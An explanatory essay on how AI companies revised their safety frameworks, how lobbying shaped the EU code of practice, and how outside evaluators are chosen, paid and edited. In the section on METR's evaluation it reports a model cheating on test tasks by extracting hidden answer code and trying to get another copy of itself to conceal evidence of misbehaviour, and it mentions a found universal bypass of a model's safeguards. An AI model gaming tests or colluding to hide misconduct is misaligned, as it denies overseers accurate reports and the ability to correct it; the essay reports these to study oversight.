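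Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) defines its AI research threshold partly by the pace of progress. If computing power and the efficiency of AI methods each normally triple in a year, the combined gain is nine times, and doubling the pace means fitting two such years into one, for a gain of 81 times. In July Anthropic specified that AI progress as a whole must speed up. If progress without AI's help would have slowed to a gain of three times a year, and AI tools brought it back to the usual nine, AI would have doubled the pace without meeting the threshold. Anthropic's reason is that it wants to detect runaway acceleration, and a steady pace might just continue.

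Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic soon declared the threshold met even under this narrower wording. It made the declaration on 10 November, based on the models and progress it expected rather than on its current models. The declaration appeared in a share prospectus, where a company can face lawsuits for leaving out important facts. The day before, Anthropic had written that its newest model, Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The declaration counts against the idea that Anthropic revises thresholds only to escape them. But it also restricts Anthropic less than it would have in 2025. It now brings extra security work, monitoring and outside review, whereas in 2025 it would have barred Anthropic from going ahead without adequate safeguards.

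Frequent revisions also make results harder to compare. According to Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026), the company had changed its thresholds for automated research and novel weapons since the previous report.

OpenAI's decision to drop persuasion was also open to criticism. The company argued that the problem needed society-wide answers and did not fit its definition of severe harm. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, points out that the old Critical threshold described a model able to persuade "almost anyone" to act against their interests, and that society could hardly prepare for such a model. There is no sign that o3 came near that level, but OpenAI no longer had to rate its ability to persuade.

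OpenAI handled a later model, Astra, differently. Its framework required the company to "halt further development" of any model rated Critical until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before a model reached that rating. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra in cybersecurity. OpenAI paused only the work on Astra that did not meet new security requirements. Whether it complied with the old text depends on whether controls announced a day after the finding count as adequate safeguards.

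The finding still disrupted OpenAI's training. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI paused about two weeks of training and put its largest training run on hold. It also made monitoring compulsory for its most capable training runs, which adds roughly 20% to computing needs. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* rated the model Critical under the existing framework, which the company had already started to rewrite.

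Google DeepMind published its first framework in May 2024. In the version Samadi describes, a model that reaches an alert threshold gets a closer assessment. If the model reaches a critical level, Google must write a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable. The main complaint against Google is about how it applied the framework, which calls for new tests when an update brings "a material increase in performance". In February 2026 a new version of its Deep Think mode scored 84.6% on a reasoning test on which Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. According to Gallagher, Google first told the Midas Project that its tests of the older model covered the update, then said it had run further tests.

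Elon Musk's company xAI barred any model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. Gallagher writes that a week later xAI released a coding model that scored 71.9%, saying the limit did not apply to coding models. A later model scored 49%, which resembles the leases written to fall just below a threshold, though a single score is weak evidence that xAI aimed to land under the limit.

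### Promises that depend on rivals

OpenAI's 2025 framework lets the company reduce its safeguards if a rival releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable protection. OpenAI must rigorously confirm that this has happened, announce the change, judge that the change does not meaningfully raise the overall risk, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

Suppose OpenAI blocks 99% of attempts to misuse a model, and a rival releases an equally capable one that blocks 60%. OpenAI could drop to 70% and still be more protective. It could also argue that the overall risk had barely changed, because attackers already had the rival's model. A third company with the same clause could then drop to 65%. Each would be describing the others accurately, but their safeguards would have fallen toward those of the least careful company.

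Anthropic has reversed the condition. It promises to delay a highly capable model if it has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have one. It also promises to match its competitors' protection if it has strong evidence that all of them can make a convincing case for safety. A single competitor that can't make that case releases Anthropic from the second promise. Because both promises require strong evidence, uncertainty also favours going ahead. Anthropic says it would still consider pausing in other situations, and its board must approve any risk report that relies heavily on comparisons with rivals.

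Clauses that tie a company's commitments to its rivals' conduct respond to a real problem. If a careful company stops while others continue, it loses customers and influence, and the world may be no safer. Companies faced a milder version of this problem with stock options, which almost none chose to count as an expense until Enron collapsed. These clauses protect a company from being undercut, but they also give it less reason to spend money on safeguards that its rivals lack.

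### Why the companies say they had to revise

OpenAI (2023) called its first framework a "living document", and Anthropic has used the same phrase. Both wrote their early thresholds before any model came near them. Anthropic says it chose its threshold for models that copy themselves partly as a placeholder while it learned more, and it later concluded that such models did not need ASL-3 safeguards. It also dropped a rule to test with a sixfold safety margin because nobody could predict capabilities that precisely. If Anthropic had kept these rules, it would have spent effort on the wrong tests.

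Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea of these policies, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that he wanted them to make companies work urgently on reducing risks. But in a passage Gallagher quotes, he says the old policy also created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". He does not think Anthropic gave in to it. If a strict duty distorts the test, loosening the duty may help the company test more honestly, much as bank regulators in 2009 could have openly tolerated low capital and left the accounts alone. GovAI also prefers honesty about constraints to promises that a company will not keep, though it worries that others will use Anthropic's example as an excuse. The comparison is imperfect because Anthropic gave itself the permission that banks would have needed from a regulator.

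### Telling learning from weakening

A revision looks more like learning if the company announced it before knowing the results it would affect, and if its reasons would have held whatever those results were. OpenAI's reading of its rule on Codex, its decision on persuasion, and Anthropic's insider exemption all fail the first test. The Astra case does better, because OpenAI applied the old threshold, at a considerable disadvantage to itself, before replacing it. Anthropic's February rewrite also fails the first test, but its argument about competitors did not depend on any one model's score.

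Failing this test does not prove bad faith, since companies may notice flaws in their rules only when a launch forces them to apply them. Outsiders also rarely know when staff first saw a result, so a test based on a date they can check would work better. A looser rule could apply only to models whose training starts after the company publishes it, while a stricter one applies at once. For the first release after a change, the company could also publish its findings under both the old and new rules, as the IASB required banks to do with their reclassified assets. Someone would need to check that the company did so, since most of the banks studied did not fully comply with the IASB's requirement.

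A company can also set the standard for a goal before it knows the result. In February 2026 Anthropic committed to finding ways around its own safeguards at least as well as the outsiders it pays to look for them, and said how it would compare the two. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company met this goal in October, nearly three months early, though Anthropic itself judged whether it had.

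### What the law requires

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and not mislead the public about whether they do. They must review the framework every year and, if they materially change it, publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. A company can therefore weaken its framework on the day it launches a model and wait up to 30 days to disclose the change and explain why. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act also requires companies to publish and follow frameworks, and the EU has its own code of practice.

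The law holds companies to what they write, which gives them a reason to promise less. Anthropic published a separate framework for legal purposes just before SB 53 took effect, and Gallagher calls it much thinner than the voluntary policy. In May 2026, three months after the Codex dispute, OpenAI (2026) published its own legal document and described some practices in the Preparedness Framework as going beyond what the law requires. That description may be accurate, but it could also make those practices harder to enforce. The law can also lead companies to promise more. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which also covers the EU code, includes risk levels for harmful manipulation, a subject close to the one OpenAI dropped in 2025.

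In March 2026 the White House recommended overriding state AI laws without proposing any federal requirement for safety frameworks, according to Gallagher. If Congress agreed, American law would no longer require developers to publish a framework or explain why they had changed it.

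## The EU code of practice for general-purpose AI: how its evaluation duties changed between drafts

A developer that writes its own safety framework can also loosen it. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires developers to evaluate their most capable general-purpose models, but the European Commission appointed independent experts to write the code of practice explaining how. Developers could still lobby these experts and could refuse to sign the code.

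### A legal duty and a voluntary code

The evaluation duty covers models with "systemic risk", which roughly means models as capable as the most advanced ones, whose harms could spread across the EU market. Article 55 of the AI Act requires their developers to evaluate them and to assess and reduce the risks, but gives little detail. The code supplies that detail, and *The European Union's AI code of practice* (Marcelin and Apraxine, 2025) calls the code key to implementing the Act.

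Companies that sign can use the code to show that they comply with the Act, although following it is not conclusive proof. ALLAI (2025), a Dutch organisation that works on AI policy, expects signatories to face fewer audits and simpler requests for information. A company that does not sign must still comply with the Act and show its compliance some other way.

The Commission's AI Office, which enforces these rules, chose 13 unpaid chairs and vice-chairs to write the code. Nearly 1,000 people from companies, civil society and academia attended the first meeting in September 2024. The chairs published drafts on 14 November 2024, 19 December 2024 and 11 March 2025, and the final text came out on 10 July 2025, ten weeks after the legal deadline. The chairs could keep a rule that most participants disliked, because they did not need the participants' consensus.

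The drafting of the code left a much thinner public record than the FASB's process does. The chairs had to sign a declaration that bars them from disclosing details of the drafting until July 2030 without the AI Office's permission. To judge whether lobbying worked, researchers have to compare the drafts with the lobbying papers that have become public.

### Who could talk to the drafters

*Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl, draws on interviews with insiders and on confidential lobbying papers. Both groups campaign against corporate influence. They found that model developers attended dedicated workshops with the chairs. The reported list for these workshops included fifteen US companies, nearly half of the total.

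About 350 other organisations could take part only through working-group meetings and crowded online plenaries. They submitted questions in advance and voted on which ones the organisers should take, but could not unmute themselves or write comments. Insiders said they never received the promised minutes of the developers' workshops. Civil society groups got their own workshop only after the third draft, and one participant recalled being told there that only minor changes were still possible.

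Google complained in January 2025 that other stakeholders "heavily outweighed" developers. They did outnumber developers, but they did not get more time with the people writing the text. The Act gives a legal basis for treating developers differently, because it lets them participate in drawing up a code while others "may support the process". The rules also bind only developers, who know their models best. These are good reasons to hold workshops with developers, but they don't justify withholding the minutes from everyone else.

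Short deadlines favoured those with the most staff. Feedback on the first draft was due by 28 November, two weeks after publication, according to the form that ACT (2024), a trade association for app makers, filled in. Investors had about as long to answer the FASB's 2009 proposals on bank assets.

The Commission also hired three organisations to support the drafting. Wavestone, a French consultancy, led the group and had helped Microsoft promote its AI assistant to French companies. Intellera belonged to Accenture, a partner of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and all three companies were paying members of the third organisation, the think tank CEPS. Insiders said the consultants reviewed or summarised written comments for the chairs. The consultants could therefore have affected which arguments the chairs noticed, but there is no evidence that they did. *Conflicted consultants influencing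 EU's AI Code* (Kroet, 2025) reports that the two campaign groups took the matter to the European Ombudsman in June 2025. A professor of public management the groups had consulted cautioned that such ties are not automatically a conflict of interest.

### What companies asked for and what they got

Some of the lobbying papers are public because Germany keeps a register of them. The Lobbyregister (2025) lists six Google papers on the code, which the company sent to German ministries and members of parliament between October 2024 and February 2025. One is 102 pages long. A shorter one, *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice* (2025), covers the second draft. An industry paper, *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, is more detailed and suggests amendments.

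The table compares these requests with the drafts and the final safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025).

| Subject | Earlier drafts | Companies' request | Final text, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluation | November: independent expert testing before release. December and March: mandatory outside assessment | Make it optional | Mandatory, with two exemptions |
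| Risks that every signatory must assess | November: six types listed. December: discrimination still on the list. March: discrimination optional | Remove discrimination, then manipulation | Weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation, plus a search for others |
| Evaluators' access | March: emphasis on seeing inside the model | Allow looser forms of collaboration | Inside access "as appropriate", and a version with the fewest safeguards |
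| Publication | December: regular public reports and performance indicators. March: indicators dropped | Disclose less and prescribe less | Full reports to the AI Office; public summaries where needed to manage risk |

Companies failed to make outside evaluation optional, and manipulation stayed on the list of risks. They got more of what they wanted on publication and on how closely the text prescribes evaluation methods.

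### Discrimination and manipulation

The six types in the first draft were cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, automated AI research, manipulation and large-scale discrimination. The final text covers automated AI research under loss of control instead of listing it separately.

The clearest match between a request and a change concerns discrimination. Corporate Europe Observatory found that Google and Microsoft used identical wording to argue that "large-scale, illegal discrimination" should become an optional risk. The third draft made it optional. The shared wording suggests that the companies coordinated, directly or through a trade association, but it does not show that they persuaded the chairs.

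The chairs could have reached the same view from the law. Under the Act, a systemic risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, whereas even a simple program that screens job applicants can discriminate against thousands of people. But several lawmakers who had negotiated the Act wrote to the Commission that they had never intended to make assessing risks to fundamental rights and democracy voluntary. Fortune (2025) reported that the lawmakers feared the EU was giving way to American technology companies and the Trump administration. Reporters Without Borders left the process over what it called industry's exorbitant weight (De La Feld (2025), in *Key part of EU AI law under attack from hi-tech industry*).

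The final text partly reversed this change. Signatories must now compile a list of possible systemic risks from five broad types, including risks to fundamental rights. The code names non-discrimination and democratic processes among the examples they "will draw upon". A company may still conclude that its model poses no systemic risk of discrimination, but it must carry out this process and describe it to the AI Office. The lawmakers' protest probably helped, although the chairs' confidentiality makes its influence as hard to prove as that of the companies.

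The industry paper also proposed that the chairs take harmful manipulation off the mandatory list, arguing that manipulation depends mostly on the product built around a model and is hard to measure in the model alone. This is partly right, since a companion app can be manipulative by design. But a developer can test how well its model persuades people, and the chairs kept manipulation on the list.

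### Outside evaluation and its two exemptions

Google's paper said that compulsory outside assessments could expose trade secrets and create bottlenecks. The industry paper added that few qualified assessors existed and that the Act allows either internal or external testing. The last objection is serious, because an introductory passage of the Act mentions both, and a code meant to explain a law should not rewrite it. The chairs nevertheless kept the duty, with a strict definition of an independent evaluator that rules out any financial dependence on the developer.

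A developer can skip the outside evaluation in two situations, one of which is when it can show that its model is "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model. The reference is usually a model that has already gone through a full risk assessment, but a model released before the code appeared can also serve if there is no reason to think it unsafe. The new model must score no higher, or only negligibly higher, on relevant benchmarks, and the developer must know of no difference that would materially raise the risk.

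If the reference model scores 50 and the developer treats two points as negligible, a new model that scores 52 needs no outside evaluation. The code does not clearly stop the developer from using that model as the next reference, so the score could reach 60 in five such steps without an outside evaluation. The AI Office could object that the risk had materially increased, and a flagship model will usually be too far ahead of its predecessor to qualify for this exemption. Requiring every reference model to have had an outside evaluation would prevent a developer from chaining exemptions in this way.

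The second exemption applies if the developer looks for qualified evaluators but fails to appoint any. A public call open for 20 working days counts as a sufficient search. The developer must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable, and must justify the exemption to the AI Office. Small evaluators with full schedules may well not respond in that time, especially if the developer offers poor terms.

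Both exemptions resemble suggestions in the industry paper. It proposed that the code merely encourage outside assessment, and only when a model posed additional risks compared with existing ones, the developer lacked in-house expertise, and qualified assessors were available. The final text has close counterparts to the first and last conditions. The chairs may already have had the same exemptions in mind, since anyone worried about a shortage of evaluators would write something similar. They did not adopt the condition about expertise, which would have excused every large developer. The final text does clarify the role of external evaluations, which Küsters had criticized as unclear in *Feedback on the Third Draft of the GPAI CoP*.

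### More for evaluators, less for the public

The industry paper objected to the third draft's emphasis on "white- or grey-box access", which lets evaluators see some or all of a model's internal workings as well as its answers. It argued for alternatives such as letting outsiders contribute to the company's own tests. The final text still lists the model's internal calculations and written reasoning as things evaluators may need, but the words "as appropriate" give the developer room to refuse.

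Other terms are firmer. The code treats 20 working days as a suitable minimum for most evaluations, and evaluators must get enough computing power to repeat their tests. Developers must also bring out at least as much of a model's ability as the people likely to misuse it could, so a company should not give its model only one try at a task if an attacker would take ten.

After release, developers must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to their most capable model and to a version with the fewest safeguards. Developers may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and normally may not delay publication of findings by more than 30 working days. These rules give some protection to evaluators who report embarrassing findings, which matters more than adding requirements for the company's own tests.

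Companies got more of what they wanted on publication. Google objected to releasing reports every six months and to performance indicators, which it said would distract from real safety. According to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the chairs removed the indicators and "sharpened the reporting Commitments" instead. Google's objection to the indicators had some merit, because under the old lease accounting rules, companies could meet a numerical test while defeating its purpose.

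Under the final code, developers send the six-monthly updates to the AI Office, usually without redactions. They publish a summary, without sensitive commercial information, only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. This is similar to a bank reporting its losses in full to its supervisor but giving investors only a summary, which would leave investors unable to check whether the supervisor had acted on the full figures.

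The drafters also accepted some smaller requests from the industry paper. Companies no longer have to file a separate assessment of their plans for each model four weeks after notifying the Commission of it, a sensible change if training was still under way. A PhD became one of several "indicative" qualifications for evaluators. Near misses stayed in the text, but mainly as a reason to review safeguards and as supporting data in reports on actual incidents.

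### Pressure from Washington and Brussels

Some politicians also wanted a lighter code. In February 2025 US Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that regulation could kill AI. The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, promised there that the code would add no "extra burden", a week after Meta and Google had criticised it. The third draft appeared a month after the summit, so this political shift could have contributed as much to the change on discrimination as any lobbying paper did.

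Euronews (2025) reported on 30 April that the US government had also sent the Commission a letter opposing the code, but the letter came too late to explain the third draft. In June, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) alleged in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* that the Commission was giving a few leading US companies privileged access as the process ended. If so, the companies failed to stop fundamental rights from being restored to the compulsory search for risks, though they may have prevented a stronger requirement.

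Copyright seems to have mattered more to the developers than evaluation did. A representative of one non-profit told the campaign groups that the resistance to outside evaluation was nothing compared with the resistance on copyright. Google had asked for copyright checks to be subject to "reasonable efforts", and the third draft used those words. Lawyers often use the phrase, so the match alone is weak evidence that Google influenced the draft, but the change went in the direction Google wanted.

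### Signatures as leverage

Twenty-six companies signed the code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it must show by other means that it meets the AI Act's rules on transparency and copyright. Meta refused to sign, calling the EU's approach "overreach" (Iyer, 2025, *Google says it will sign EU’s AI code of practice*). Google said the final version "comes closer to supporting Europe's innovation and economic goals" but kept its reservations, according to Agence Europe's *Google and xAI announce they will adhere to AI Code of Practice*. Bitkom, the German digital industry association, welcomed the safety rules' focus on results instead of prescribed methods.

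The Commission needed developers to sign the code and would have been embarrassed if no large developer had done so. This gave developers a form of influence that companies lack over the FASB. One civil society representative thought the drafters wanted to give developers "enough to get them to sign". The closest parallel in accounting is from 1962, when large audit firms announced that they would ignore the rule on the investment tax credit.

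Developers had less leverage than those firms, because the Act applied to them even if they refused the code. The Commission could also have imposed common rules if the code had failed. That possibility gave companies a reason to accept a text they disliked, and it may explain why compulsory outside evaluation stayed in the code.

The AI Office's enforcement powers began in August 2026 for new models and will extend to older ones in 2027 (SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025)). Four months of enforcement provide little evidence of whether the duties work. The office could most usefully publish how often developers claim each exemption, because developers must justify every use to the office and outsiders cannot otherwise count the claims.

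### Who keeps the standards up to date

The code requires "state-of-the-art" evaluations but doesn't specify the methods, so somebody has to decide what counts as state of the art as models change. Paskov, Berglund and colleagues (2024), in *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce*, proposed giving this job to a vetted group of independent researchers within the institutions the AI Act created. The group could be part of the Act's scientific panel of independent experts or its advisory forum. The scientific panel seems the safer choice, because the forum also represents industry.

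The group would maintain standards for four qualities. A result should be correct for the test as run, hold outside the test, and come out the same when someone repeats the test. Other organisations should be able to run the test on their own equipment. The final code requires the first three. Paskov and colleagues warn that rigid standards could do harm in such a young field, so they want a standing body that can revise them.

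The signatories have since set up a taskforce. According to the Commission's page, as quoted by AI for Less Suffering, the AI Office chairs this Signatory Taskforce, which helps to apply the code coherently. Companies that have to follow a rule will have useful questions about it. But if their answers gradually define the state of the art, the companies will be updating the standard they are evaluated against, and only the AI Office, as chair, will be there to stop them.

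Europe's usual process for setting technical standards gives companies a larger role. Two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, run a joint committee, JTC 21, which writes standards for the AI Act's high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. National standards bodies send the members, whose employers usually pay for their time. In January 2025, the same campaigners reported that 55% of the 143 members came from companies or consultancies.

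The committee missed the Commission's April 2025 deadline for the standards. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules, partly because the standards were not ready. Companies covered by those rules stood to gain from the delay, but that does not mean they caused it, since the committee works by consensus across many countries on a subject with few settled methods. The chairs of the code, whose subject was equally unsettled, finished only ten weeks late, largely because they could write a rule without waiting for everyone to agree.

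## Outside evaluators: who picks them, pays them and edits what they publish

Developers were inviting outsiders to test their models, on privately agreed terms, years before the EU code set minimum terms for outside evaluators. METR, a non-profit, has worked this way with OpenAI and Anthropic since 2023. The developer has choices at almost every stage of such an evaluation, from the invitation to the final text.

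### One evaluation, step by step

METR (2026) published its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, on 26 June, with an unusually frank account of the terms.

| Stage | What happened | What OpenAI could decide |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | METR tested the model in partnership with OpenAI | Whether to invite anyone, and whom |
| Contract | METR worked under a standard non-disclosure agreement | What METR had to keep secret |
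| Access | METR got the final model, a "railfree" version and the model's raw written reasoning | Which versions and records to share |
| Testing | METR ran its own software tasks and read OpenAI's answers to a questionnaire | Which internal results and incidents to reveal |
| Review | OpenAI's legal and communications staff approved the text | Whether conclusions based on non-public information could appear |

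OpenAI was fairly generous with access, but METR's main test still went badly. The test estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same scaffold. On one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR estimated a time horizon of about 11 hours when counting cheating as failure, 71 hours when excluding those attempts, and more than 270 hours when counting them as successes.

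METR considered none of these figures robust. It still concluded, partly from benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied, that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold in that area. The conclusion may well be right, but an outside check that relies on the developer's own figures is less independent than it looks. A financial auditor also works from the client's records, but can ask the client's bank to confirm a balance.

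OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR says both sides informally understood that OpenAI would check only for confidential material, and that the review changed neither METR's conclusions nor its tone. The published text makes this believable, since it reports the cheating and mentions the model's attempts to have another copy of itself conceal evidence of misbehaviour. But METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight or accountability".

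Developers also decide how much time evaluators get. When METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 in September, Anthropic gave it remote access for ten business days, half the minimum the EU code suggests. That was enough for five tasks. METR (2026) had the same ten days for Claude Mythos 5.1 and relied mainly on what Anthropic told it: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. METR called both assessments preliminary. Ten days may be enough to run existing tests, but it leaves little time to design a new one if the model behaves as oddly as Sol did.

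After the evaluation, the developer chooses how to cite it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 says that internal measures do not show AI doubling the company's pace of development, and that external testing "produced findings consistent with this determination". METR's summary in the same document says its work was not meant to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies. Both statements can be true, but a reader who saw only Anthropic's might think an outsider had checked the threshold.

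### Who gets invited

A developer can avoid an evaluator altogether. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported on 9 September that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to a leading British institute. Two weeks later, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relayed reports that the UK's AI Security Institute would not get to test new models from OpenAI or Anthropic.

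The institute is a government body with a record of finding problems. Its experts had earlier found a single way around GPT-5.5's safeguards that worked for every malicious hacking request OpenAI gave them. There is no evidence that the institute lost its access because of this result. But a developer that wanted fewer such findings could simply stop sending models, and outsiders could not tell whether it had stopped for that reason or an innocent one.

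METR's record suggests how much an evaluator needs the developer's goodwill. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluation reports, 12 of them done in partnership with the developer. The other three covered models from DeepSeek and Qwen, Chinese developers that publish their models for anyone to download. METR can also test a closed model without the company's help once it is on sale, but by then the company has already decided to release it.

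According to the same page, METR takes no payment for this work, though it accepts access and free use of models, some of which it uses for its own research and engineering. Anthropic does pay another evaluator, Accenture, to place staff inside the company. Anthropic said in the same announcement that pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*).

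Whether a developer pays an evaluator is an imperfect guide to how much the evaluator depends on it. A consultancy as large as Accenture could lose one evaluation contract with little effect on its business, while METR could not do most of its work if the leading developers stopped cooperating. But METR has no fee to protect, and a consultancy may hope to sell the same client other services.

### The dispute over publication rights

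In September 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei said outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI promised them "editorial independence" a few days later. But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported on 13 October that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. Its sources were two unnamed people familiar with the talks.

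Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted strict control until at least 5 October, according to Stan's (2026) summary of the Reuters account, *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed. Anthropic told Reuters that its established evaluators choose their own methods and decide what to publish, but that it reserves the right to approve reports by newcomers until those evaluators know its models better. OpenAI denied wanting a veto over entire reports. It said that it usually cuts confidential passages and that evaluators are free to mention any large cuts.

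These answers are hard to reconcile with the companies' earlier agreements. In June, OpenAI had required METR to get its approval for the whole post on Sol. Anthropic could "review and edit" METR's (2026) summary on Claude Mythos 5.2, although METR had to approve the final version and the text was for Anthropic's own document. The companies may have changed their minds under pressure, or they may never have considered removing details to be editorial control.

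The argument about trade secrets is serious. An evaluator working inside a company can learn how it trains its models, which rivals would want to know, and METR has dealings with several of those rivals. METR thinks it "very reasonable" for developers to check reports for sensitive material. Reuters reports that the two sides discussed having employees observe the evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working inside two companies at once. But staff may speak less freely to an evaluator if a colleague is listening, and an evaluator who sees only one company cannot easily tell whether its practices are unusual.

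Secrets and safety evidence are often the same information, as a person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters. For example, to judge whether AI has dangerously sped up a company's research, an evaluator needs to know how fast that research is going and why, which a competitor would also like to know.

METR tried to limit the effect of developer edits in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, say whether the findings depended on the missing material, and give its main conclusions about risk. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove information that could speed up other developers. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

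The arrangement at least lets readers tell a harmless cut from an important one. In the spring, when Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR could state that, except where the report noted it, no company had removed anything important to the conclusions. When METR published the October assessment on 5 November, readers learned that evidence important to its conclusions had been removed. They still had to take METR's word for what the hidden evidence meant, and METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations.

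One disclosed detail suggests why this matters. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of a report that Anthropic wrote in August. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

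The public sentence was technically accurate, just as it was accurate to describe a lease at 89% as under the 90% threshold. Anthropic's own threshold for AI research also uses a multiple of two, so readers had good reason to care whether the company was far below it or almost at it. They found out only because an outsider had read the private version and could publish the comparison.

Evaluators working under such agreements do publish criticism. In March, METR read an unredacted report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, and METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found that the evidence was generally presented clearly. But METR (2026) wrote of another Anthropic report, which argued that the risk from automated research was very low, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." Such direct criticism suggests that METR was not concerned only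 with being invited back.

### AEF-1 and its critics

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, has written a standard for independence called AEF-1. The standard sets out what its full title calls "minimum operating conditions" for independent evaluations, and it comes with a checklist that METR has used in its reports. Joe Bak-Coleman, a researcher and critic of the forum, quotes and attacks several of the standard's clauses in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026).

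| Clause | What it requires | What it would still allow, on Bak-Coleman's reading |
|---|---|---|
| 2.2 | The developer had no organisational or financial control over the evaluator | Control by a rival of that developer |
| 2.4(3) | The evaluator discloses any equity stake a competitor holds in it | The stake itself |
| 2.4(5) | The evaluator says whether staff on the project also work for the developer or a direct competitor | A pending job offer, a job that ended last month, or past consulting |

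How clause 2.2 applies to payment depends on the meaning of "control". Suppose an evaluator earns $4 million of its $10 million income from one developer. The developer doesn't own the evaluator or appoint its managers, so it arguably has no control, yet the evaluator would have to lay people off if it lost that client. The EU code is stricter because it rules out any financial dependence on the developer.

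As an example on ownership, Bak-Coleman cites Goodfire, an AI interpretability company that OpenAI announced as an embedded assessor in November 2026. Anthropic had invested in Goodfire in April 2025. If Anthropic still holds the stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would still allow the assessment. There is no sign that Anthropic controls Goodfire. Anthropic would benefit from a harsh report on OpenAI, so this conflict could make the report wrong, but it would not make a model look safer than it is. American heart associations have a stricter rule for the panels that write their medical guidelines. A panelist with ties to a competing manufacturer may join the discussion but may not vote on the affected recommendations.

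The clause on employment is the weakest of the three because it covers only people who hold both jobs at the same time. One member of the team that assessed Anthropic in October had been talking to Anthropic about a job, but the answer on the checklist for simultaneous employment was "No". Another researcher left OpenAI for METR and then worked on a report that covered OpenAI, and this was not on the checklist.

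Some of this criticism applies to the checklist more than to the standard. Clause 2.4 also has a general requirement to disclose potential conflicts clearly, which would seem to cover talks about a job. METR evidently thought so, since it disclosed the job talks that Bak-Coleman cites. But people under deadline pressure answer the questions on the checklist, so it should ask about recent jobs and job offers.

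Bak-Coleman points out that scientific journals routinely ask authors about their recent interests, and that *PNAS* asks about the past 48 months. That period reaches back almost to the launch of ChatGPT, so a large share of the people who know how frontier models work would have something to disclose. Disqualifying them for a past job would be a problem, but *PNAS* only asks for disclosure, which is a very small burden for an honest evaluator.

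Disclosure does much less to address evaluators' fear of losing future access. Bak-Coleman imagines an evaluator who worries that anything short of a glowing report will mean no job offer and no further invitations. Every evaluator that needs the developer's permission has this worry, so disclosing it would add the same statement to every form. Removing the worry would require changing who chooses the evaluator.

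The last objection concerns donors. An earlier post, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), traces how wealthy people invest in AI companies and also fund charities that fund many of the forum's members, while staff move between the companies, charities and members. Bak-Coleman compares this to a hypothetical in which BP and Shell take the place of the AI companies and an evaluator is called "Cleaner Futures". In the second post, Bak-Coleman adds that AEF-1 does not require those donors to disclose their stakes in AI companies.

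The comparison is effective, but it assumes that the donors want a favourable report. Many of these charities fund work on AI because they fear AI will cause a catastrophe, so their money might equally push evaluators toward alarm. Carpenter and Moss would insist that ties alone do not prove capture. Bak-Coleman is concerned with whether the public can trust the arrangement, and does not claim to have found a report that the money changed. METR uses much the same test in its conflict policy: whether full details would give a reasonable outsider "materially less trust in the assessment".

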